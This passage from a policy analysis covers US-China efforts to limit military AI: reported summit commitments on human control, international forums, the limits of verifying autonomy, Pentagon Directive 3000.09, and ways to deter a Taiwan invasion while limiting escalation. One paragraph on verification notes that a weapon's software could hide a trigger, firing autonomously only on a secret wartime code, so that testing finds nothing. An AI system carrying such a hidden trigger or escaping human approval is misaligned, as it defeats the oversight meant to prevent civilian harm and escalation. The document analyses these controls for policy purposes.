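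Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account since. Xi could easily have made such a commitment, because the PLA's newspaper regularly insists that humans must have the final authority. But Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. The senior Chinese officials named as present were Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, none of them a military officer. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work. The reported promise is weak evidence of what the PLA will do until Beijing repeats it in its own words.

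It is also unclear whether the planned November exchange took place. The governments had announced no date by 17 November, and neither seems to have reported a session afterwards. Washington could count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. But the leaders also had to discuss tariffs, farm exports and Iran, which left little time for comparing methods of testing AI. They are due to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

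### Wider forums

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed the voluntary declaration, but China has not. It asks governments to test military AI properly and to be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States left that out of the version that other countries endorsed in November 2023. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima a year later to keep human control over nuclear weapons.

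Support from both countries has weakened at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in 2023, both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, the United States backed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not.

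Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on particularly harmful weapons. They decide by consensus, so any country can block a treaty. The United States has argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient and has opposed a new binding treaty. China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that meet all five of these conditions: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and can teach themselves new behaviour. The ban would not cover a drone that its operators could shut down, so China could support it and still build almost everything the PLA is known to want.

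Beijing says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. When reporters asked in November about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, a foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" groups (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)). China has more influence at the UN than in a group that Washington assembles. But a single objection can stop a treaty in the UN talks, so Beijing's preference for them does not show that it wants strict rules.

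### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan, writing two weeks before Shenzhen, argues that the September arrangements are *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. An arms control agreement would limit what its members may develop, test, deploy or use. In her view, the arrangements set no such limits, provide no means of verification or enforcement, and would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them.

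Her distinction helps clarify what the arrangements can achieve. A working alert channel could prevent a misunderstanding even if both countries bought autonomous weapons as fast as they could, so continued military competition would not prove that the channel had failed. There is also no reason to expect it to slow an arms race. Bessent's account of Shenzhen is a partial exception, because the ban he described on launching major operations autonomously would be a limit. But there is no published text, no definition of "major" and no way to check compliance.

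Even a modest measure can conflict with military secrecy. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make a crisis over military AI less likely from those that limit the harm of one. An alert channel could do both, but only if governments use it honestly. An American official who reported that targeting software had misidentified Chinese ships would also reveal how to fool it. Replying in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues that the two countries must overcome this kind of security dilemma to build confidence. Governments may therefore be more willing to report a runaway commercial model than a fault in a weapon.

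### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Lonergan thinks the Cold War history of such measures can help us judge their prospects now. The most encouraging precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and cut across each other's paths, and they sometimes collided. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Under the 1972 agreement, the two navies were to stop pointing guns and missile launchers at each other's ships, signal their intentions, give notice of dangerous exercises, and meet every year to discuss complaints. Serious incidents became much less common, and the navies kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

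The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, which continued to collide, and it could not settle disputes about where ships had a right to go. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow thought the American ships had no right to be there.

It worked as well as it did largely because both crews could see and photograph violations as they happened, and because naval officers who understood the problem met to discuss it. But both governments may be unaware of an AI incident for months, as Australia's was of the Medicare breach. An alert channel between Washington and Beijing cannot help until the company that built the system notices the problem and tells its own government.

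The comparison is also less encouraging because the United States and China already have similar rules. They set up regular maritime safety talks in 1998 and agreed rules for encounters at sea in 2014, extending them to aircraft in 2015. Yet in June 2023 a Chinese destroyer crossed within about 150 yards of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. That October the Pentagon said Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. They made fewer after Biden and Xi met in November. The rules had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders told their pilots to be more careful.

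Moscow wanted safer encounters partly because its ships sailed close to American ones around the world. Most encounters that worry Washington today happen near China. Beijing thinks American forces should not be operating there at all, and Chinese officials have compared safety rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt.

### Unanswered calls

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a hotline in 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said that such a line had rung for hours in an empty room when Washington used it. China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese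 balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The military talks resumed only after the summit in November 2023.

Chinese officers may leave calls unanswered because they cannot say anything until party leaders have agreed on a position. Beijing also refuses contact to show displeasure. More phone lines would not solve either problem.

The AI channel might do better because trade negotiators already speak often and both sides want their talks to continue. But Beijing could suspend the channel during a trade dispute, just as it suspended military talks over Taiwan, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Even if a trade official answered, he would need information from the PLA to explain a drone's behaviour, and the PLA might not provide it.

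### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on nuclear limits partly because they could count missiles, but inspectors sometimes had to distinguish weapons that looked alike. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from outside, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

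No instrument can do the same for autonomy. Suppose a treaty allowed drone boats but required a person to approve every target. An inspector might find a camera, a computer, a radio and a missile on board, but a boat would need all of these whether it always required approval or sometimes fired without it. The difference could be one line of software, which the navy could change by radio after the inspector left.

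Handing over the software would not solve the problem. The inspector would still need proof that every boat ran the same version, and would also learn how to fool the boats. Modern AI models also consist largely of numbers that developers set by training, so reading them does not reveal what a model will do. Researchers are trying to translate these numbers into understandable concepts, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

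Testing could find some violations. If a boat fired without permission in one encounter out of 10,000, inspectors would need about 30,000 realistic tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. But if its owner had programmed it to fire without permission only after receiving a secret wartime code, inspectors could run a million tests and find nothing.

AI also changes faster than governments negotiate. The talks that led to the INF Treaty began in 1981 and took six years, longer than ChatGPT had been public by December 2026. Private companies develop much of the technology, so a treaty would need their cooperation too. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for arms control on AI and that confidence-building measures are a better place to start.

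Good verification technology is not enough to preserve an agreement either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had detailed inspection rules. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### What they could check instead

The easiest way to limit the most advanced AI models is to limit computing hardware. Few companies make the best chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them uses more than 100 megawatts of power, so its buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Governments could declare their largest sites and let inspectors count the chips. But the inspectors would miss chips at undeclared sites, including those smuggled into China. Counting chips would also miss most autonomous weapons, because the software that guides a drone can run on a computer that uses less power than a light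 bulb. Nor would a count show whether a data centre was training medical or targeting models, and it could switch between them from one week to the next.

Test records could show whether a military takes safety seriously. The two governments could begin by comparing test methods, as Bessent expects them to do for commercial models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with technical information that isn't sensitive, according to EconoTimes. A more ambitious agreement could require each military to log who approved every strike. Each military could publish a digital fingerprint of its log every day. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents but would later show whether anyone had altered them. After an incident, the other side could ask to see the relevant entry.

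The fingerprint cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the log was complete. That is a serious weakness because PLA units have falsified training and maintenance records. The Pentagon also would not want to show China its strike logs. Test results go out of date quickly, because they describe one version of the software and the next may behave differently.

Inspectors and satellites could check some deployments, for example by counting large drone submarines in port or looking for launchers on an island where an agreement had banned them. If the two countries agreed to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines, inspectors could use radiation detectors much as they did under the INF Treaty. Small drones would be much harder to count. If each boxed drone took up a twentieth of a cubic metre, the 60,000 that the Pentagon plans to buy from its second Gauntlet would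 fit into about 45 large shipping containers. Counting also cannot show how a weapon's targets are chosen. A drone with no radio link must fly its mission without human help, but a drone with one may also be operating without human control.

Conduct at sea and in the air is the easiest to check, since both militaries already film and track each other. They could agree that uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from crewed ships, show recognisable lights and never point a weapon at a passing vessel. Radar would show a violation of the distance rule within seconds. These rules would address some of the most likely accidents without either side having to reveal its software. They would not cover underwater drones, just as the 1972 agreement did not cover submarines. Monitoring would also not show whether a person or a machine had steered a boat too close, or whether a boat that had kept its distance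 for years carried software that would let it choose its own targets in a war.

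## Ways to gain military advantage while limiting escalation

Inspectors cannot see what a drone's software would do in a war, so limits on military AI depend heavily on each government's own decisions. Without a treaty, the United States could buy weapons that threaten an invasion fleet more than China's nuclear forces, decide in advance which targets not to attack, and restrict its own military AI. But most of these measures would cost money or reduce the speed or firepower of US forces, and some of the weapons are less defensive than their supporters suggest.

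### Denying the sea without controlling it

An essay for AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, distinguishes between controlling an area and denying it to someone else. An army that wants to control an island must keep troops, ships and supplies there, while an opponent can deny it the island just by using cheap missiles and drones to make staying too dangerous. Russian missiles have done heavy damage deep inside Ukraine, but they have not let Russia take land quickly, because the soldiers needed to hold it are exposed to Ukrainian drones.

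If neither side could operate safely around Taiwan, that should suit the United States, which is not trying to take territory. China would have to supply an army across about 100 miles of water, so its landing would fail.

This argument is weakest in the case of a blockade. A no-man's-land at sea would stop tankers as well as landing ships, and Taiwan would soon run out of natural gas. The AEI essay concedes that China could win with denial weapons alone if Taiwan's leaders gave in under pressure. Taiwan would therefore also need large stores of fuel and a way to escort ships into port.

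Sea mines and truck-mounted anti-ship missiles are the least provocative denial weapons. A missile with a range of 75 miles, fired from Taiwan's west coast, could hit ships across most of the Taiwan Strait but could not reach the mainland. A mine does nothing until a ship comes near it. But both have to be in place before a war starts, and careless mining could close the ports that Taiwan needs to survive a blockade.

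Undersea drones would exploit the PLA's difficulty in finding submarines. Jones and colleagues want cheap ones that can gather intelligence, jam signals, lay and clear mines, carry supplies and attack ships. Besides the Navy's slow record with such craft, the main objection is that a drone able to stalk a transport ship might also follow a Chinese submarine carrying nuclear missiles. The US could keep its drones away from those submarines' patrol areas, but China could not verify this.

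Dispersed bases would make a Chinese first strike less rewarding. If it takes 36 missiles to close Kadena to fighters for four days, closing six such bases would take 216, though closing small airstrips would take fewer. The United States has arranged for its forces to deploy periodically to Japanese islands near Taiwan, such as Yonaguni and Ishigaki, and has signed new agreements with Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Every site needs fuel, repair crews and protection, and *The Arsenal of Democracy* describes logistics as the weakest part of the American position. It recommends storing supplies at dispersed, hardened sites and making the US command in the Pacific solely responsible for moving them around the area China's missiles can reach. Host governments could still refuse to let US forces fight from their territory.

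### Combining old and new weapons

Neither work advocates replacing the existing fleet with drones. *The Arsenal of Democracy* describes two ways navies have responded to new technology. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. A few decades earlier, many strategists had expected cheap torpedo boats to make battleships obsolete, but the large navies kept their battleships and built destroyers to protect them. The article recommends this second approach for the surface fleet. It cites Donald Rumsfeld's attempt to transform US forces in the 2000s as a warning, because key programmes arrived years late, by which time China was fielding similar technology.

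Keeping old weapons while buying new ones is expensive. According to the AEI essay, if the budget is flat, the Pentagon can improve the size, readiness or modernisation of its force only by cutting one of the other two. One proposal is to move money from the Army to the Navy and Air Force, but the essay concedes that it is hard to win support for this while Russia, Iran and North Korea are cooperating more closely.

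Attack submarines show how long some of the investments would take. The US Navy has fewer than 50, and less than 60 percent of them, or fewer than 30, are operational at any time. It wants 66. Even if shipyards delivered two a year and the Navy retired none, reaching 66 would take more than eight years. At the recent rate of 1.2 a year, it would take more than 13. *The Arsenal of Democracy* calls for a large one-time investment in the shipyards and their suppliers, partly with allied money.

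The article also calls for networks that keep working after losses. US forces rely on a small number of fragile satellites, so it recommends buying into commercial constellations of many small satellites and fielding thousands of cheap drones as sensors. Decoys and jamming would confuse Chinese targeting. If China could not tell 10 real launchers from 30 decoys, it would waste three-quarters of the missiles it fired at them.

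Such networks seem fairly safe, since a government that expects to keep its communications has less reason to strike early. But the article also proposes that allied and neutral countries share the satellites, so that an attack on them would be an attack on a large coalition. This might deter Beijing. If it did not, a war over Taiwan could spread to countries that had only bought a communications service.

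### Whether long-range weapons are defensive

The AEI essay calls mines and short-range missiles "defensive denial", and longer-range missiles, advanced drones and uncrewed naval craft "offensive denial". The offensive denial weapons cannot occupy territory, but they can attack targets far from the place they protect.

Geography makes it hard to avoid threatening the Chinese mainland. A missile that can reach the Taiwan Strait from Okinawa or Guam can also reach the mainland. The farther a launcher is from China's own missiles, the more range it needs, and the more of China it threatens. Even the cheap LUCAS drone could fly from Taiwan well into mainland China.

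Even a long-range missile poses little danger to a silo if it can only recognise ships. But LRASM is an anti-ship version of JASSM, a land-attack missile, so Chinese planners could not safely assume that a bomber was carrying only anti-ship missiles. The Pentagon could reassure them a little by buying more anti-ship missiles than land-attack ones, since its budget is public.

Some recommendations in *The Arsenal of Democracy* would not limit escalation. It stresses that the side that strikes effectively first tends to win a naval battle, which is a reason to shoot early in a crisis. It also says the United States may need to put nuclear-armed cruise missiles on vessels in the region if China's nuclear build-up continues. The United States probably needs long-range conventional missiles, because it cannot count on having bases near Taiwan, but it should not expect Beijing to see them as defensive.

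### Attacking the PLA's networks

Jones and colleagues recommend that in a war the United States aggressively attack the PLA's classified and unclassified networks, using cyberattacks, jamming, missiles and weapons that affect satellites. The aim would be to create uncertainty about orders and worsen tensions between commanders and political commissars. PLA officers wait for permission to act, so the army might stop functioning if they didn't receive it.

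However, some of the same networks may also serve China's nuclear forces. Suppose that during a landing, American planners find 20 command posts and relay stations that pass orders to the invasion force, and are 95 percent sure that each one carries no nuclear communications. If the errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 carries nuclear communications. With only four targets, the chance would be 19 percent.

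The planners have several options:

1. **Attack every network they can reach.** This would do the most to slow the PLA's missile strikes and landings. It is also the most likely to convince Chinese leaders that the United States is trying to disarm them or bring down the government.
2. **Attack only the landing force's own links**, such as radios on transport ships and command posts on the beaches. Troops ashore would struggle to call for supplies or air support, but missile units on the mainland could keep firing at US bases.
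3. **Jam links instead of destroying them.** The Americans could stop jamming if they discovered a mistake. Chinese officers would not know that the damage was temporary, however, and might not wait to find out.
4. **Hold the wider attack in reserve.** Washington could tell Beijing privately that it would leave national command posts alone as long as China did not attack their American equivalents. Preparing the cyberattack might still mean entering those networks beforehand, which could cause the same alarm if China noticed.
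5. **Leave the networks alone and sink ships.** This avoids the nuclear danger from attacks on command systems, but US forces would probably lose more aircraft and ships.

Jamming the landing force's communications while holding the wider attack in reserve looks like the best starting point. Most of the benefit for stopping an invasion comes from disrupting units that have to react within minutes, and those units are the least likely to handle nuclear orders. The choice depends on how well American intelligence can tell their networks from the ones that carry nuclear orders, which outsiders cannot judge.

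Deliberately spreading confusion could also make a war harder to end. If Chinese officers learn to distrust their orders, they may distrust an order to stop fighting, and Washington would need Beijing to be able to enforce a ceasefire.

### Directive 3000.09

Software could carry out much of an attack on networks, but the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, exempts cyber capabilities, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, said other rules covered those capabilities.

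The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons systems in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that American officers often talk about keeping humans "in the loop" but that this is not official policy. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that lacks a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must also follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

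A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the directive's 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers but no major new limits. Officials can waive the directive's requirements, and Congress included a section on notification of such waivers in the 2026 defence act, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

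On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

A week after Trump's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revised autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Gallego wrote that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, can be shut off and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that weakening them would risk friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous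 weapons policy* (2026)).

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put stricter rules into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would require ways for operators to intervene, a fallback to manual control, and records of how a system chose its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but the Pentagon could still use AI to choose nuclear targets. Liang was unsure whether the bill would pass, and the House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

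CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover software that selects targets and sends weapons to attack them, since the decision to kill may be made in that software and not in the drone. That would close a gap. The paper also warns that caution has a downside, because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from them. But elsewhere it says that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. The downside of caution is therefore probably smaller than the warning implies.

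Rules can limit escalation only if they are followed. In October 2026 government auditors found that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could apply one set of limits to every service's drones. But the mission statement quoted by Vincent is about building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention escalation.

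### What control costs in speed

The risk of waiting for human approval depends on the target. A landing ship travelling at 15 knots moves only half a nautical mile in two minutes, so an officer can take that long to approve an attack on it with little disadvantage. A cruise missile flying at 550 miles an hour covers about 18 miles in the same time, and could hit a ship that was still waiting for permission to defend itself. It makes sense to let ships shoot down incoming missiles automatically while requiring a person to approve attacks on crewed ships, satellites or targets in mainland China.

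Jamming makes it harder to require human approval for each attack, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive it. A commander could instead approve attacks on landing ships in a defined part of the Taiwan Strait for six hours, after which the drones would have to return or shut down. Some targets would escape by staying outside the area. China's use of civilian ferries is a worse problem, since software might not be able to tell a ferry full of soldiers from one full of passengers.

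Testing delays new weapons more than it delays software updates. If a drone's developers released new software every month and testers needed two weeks for each version, units would be using software between two and six weeks old. That delay is small compared with the benefit of finding a fault before a war. A new weapon might need months of trials against jamming and decoys, and a government that expected an invasion soon might reasonably shorten them.

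Scharre also wants "circuit breakers", like the rules that stop trading when share prices move too sharply. He admits that there is "no good way to do that in warfare", because nobody can pause both sides' forces the way an exchange can halt all trading.

Each military could install its own circuit breakers, which would make automated systems wait for human approval before certain actions. A destroyer in automatic mode might be free to shoot down missiles but unable to fire at the ship that launched them until an officer agreed. This would interrupt the chain reaction feared in a flash war, but the enemy ship might fire again during the delay. An enemy that learned the rule could exploit it, so the pause should be short and apply only to counter-attacks. A pause that bound both sides would be safer, but China would have to agree to it.

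### What allies can add

According to the AEI essay, allies should stop building smaller copies of the American military. The United States needs carriers and bombers because it has to move forces between regions, but Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines do not, and could concentrate on missiles, mines and drones that make the first island chain dangerous for Chinese ships.

On 27 August 2026, Taiwan's legislature approved NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) over six years for drones and uncrewed boats, according to *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026). The cabinet had asked for 208,200 attack drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats, but the legislature passed the opposition's version, which sets no quantities and puts more emphasis on building up a domestic industry. It also caps spending at NT$40 billion a year unless the legislature votes to raise the cap, so Taiwan could spend only a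 third of the money in the first two years. A domestic industry would help in the long run, but these drones may not arrive in large numbers before the dangerous period that US officials expect after the 2028 election.

Japan can help supply missiles as well as provide bases. *The Arsenal of Democracy* recommends making missiles jointly with Japan, which needs similar weapons and has the factories and skills. American export rules slow such projects. Australia's main contribution would be its distance from China. US Marines already rotate through Darwin, and submarines can operate from Perth, which is beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. Under AUKUS, a submarine pact with Britain and the United States, Australia could also repair American boats and help pay for the shipyards.

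The AEI essay acknowledges a drawback of specialising in denial. An anti-ship missile is useful in a war but not when a Chinese coastguard ship rams a supply boat. A country that had bought missiles instead of patrol ships would have to call on the US Navy, which could turn a local clash into a confrontation between the US and China. Allies therefore need to keep some ordinary patrol ships, even though these would be easy to sink in a war.

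### Assurances on Taiwan's status

A threat deters only if the other side expects to be better off by complying. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in the 1960s with the example of a gunman who says "one more step and I shoot", who must also convince the other person that he won't shoot if they stop. Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen applied this to Taiwan in Foreign Affairs in 2023, arguing that military threats alone could fail if Beijing thought Washington was using its protection of the island to make the separation from China permanent.

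A simple example shows how weapons and assurances work together. Suppose Beijing values taking Taiwan at +10, a failed invasion at −8, losing the island for good at −10 and the present situation at 0. With a 20 percent chance of success, an invasion is worth −4.4, so waiting is better unless Beijing thinks the chance of losing Taiwan peacefully is above 44 percent. If new missiles cut the invasion's chance of success to 10 percent, invading is worth −6.2 and the threshold rises to 62 percent. But if Beijing came to see a 70 percent chance of losing the island by waiting, it would attack with or without the new missiles.

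Washington could say that it does not support Taiwanese independence, opposes either side changing the status quo by force, and would accept any settlement that Taiwan's people freely agreed to. It could also avoid official visits and permanent bases on the island. It could still sell Taiwan mines and missiles, although Beijing would probably object to those sales too.

American assurances to China about Taiwan cost little money, but they can frighten Taiwan's voters and encourage Beijing to ask for more. They are also easy to withdraw. In February 2025 the State Department removed from its website a sentence saying that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. No American president can bind the next one, or control what Taiwan's government does. If Chinese leaders have decided that they must have the island by a certain date, assurances will not change their minds. But assurances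 might work if Beijing is still undecided, as American intelligence suggests, and giving them does not weaken the forces that would have to fight if they failed.

### Comparing the measures

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Deterrent value | Escalation risk | Time to field | Need for Chinese cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and short-range anti-ship missiles | High against a landing, low against a blockade | Low, because they barely threaten the mainland | A few years, depending on production and arms sales | None |
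| Undersea drones | High in large numbers, because the PLA is poor at finding submarines | Medium, because they might follow nuclear missile submarines | Long for large craft, given the delays to Orca | None |
| Dispersed bases and supplies | Medium to high, because a first strike would achieve less | Low, though Beijing would object to new sites | Several years, and hosts must agree | None |
| Decoys and resilient networks | Medium, because US forces could keep fighting after losses | Low, unless shared satellites draw in other countries | Short for decoys, longer for satellites | None |
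| Long-range missiles and drones | High, because they need no bases near Taiwan | Medium to high, because they can hit the mainland | Soon for cheap drones, years for missiles | None |
| More attack submarines | High, because they are hard to find | Medium, because they also threaten missile submarines | More than eight years to reach the Navy's goal | None |
| Jamming only the landing force's links | Medium, because mainland missile units could still fire | Medium, because Beijing may not recognise the limits | Unknown, because the tools are secret | None, but safer if Beijing believes the limits |
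| Attacking all PLA networks | Possibly high, but hard to show in advance | High, because it could cut off nuclear commanders | Unknown, because the tools are secret | None |
| Human approval and testing | Indirect, because the weapons become more reliable | Reduces risk | Weeks for software updates, months for new weapons | None |
| Circuit breakers | Little | Reduces risk, if an enemy cannot exploit the pause | Short for rules on US forces | Needed for a pause on both sides |
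| Allied missiles and drones | High, because China would face more launchers | Medium, because more countries could be drawn in | Years, as Taiwan's six-year budget shows | None, but allies must agree |
| Assurances on Taiwan | High if Beijing is undecided, none if it is determined to attack | Reduces risk, unless Beijing sees weakness | Immediate to state, slow to earn belief | High, because Beijing has to believe them |
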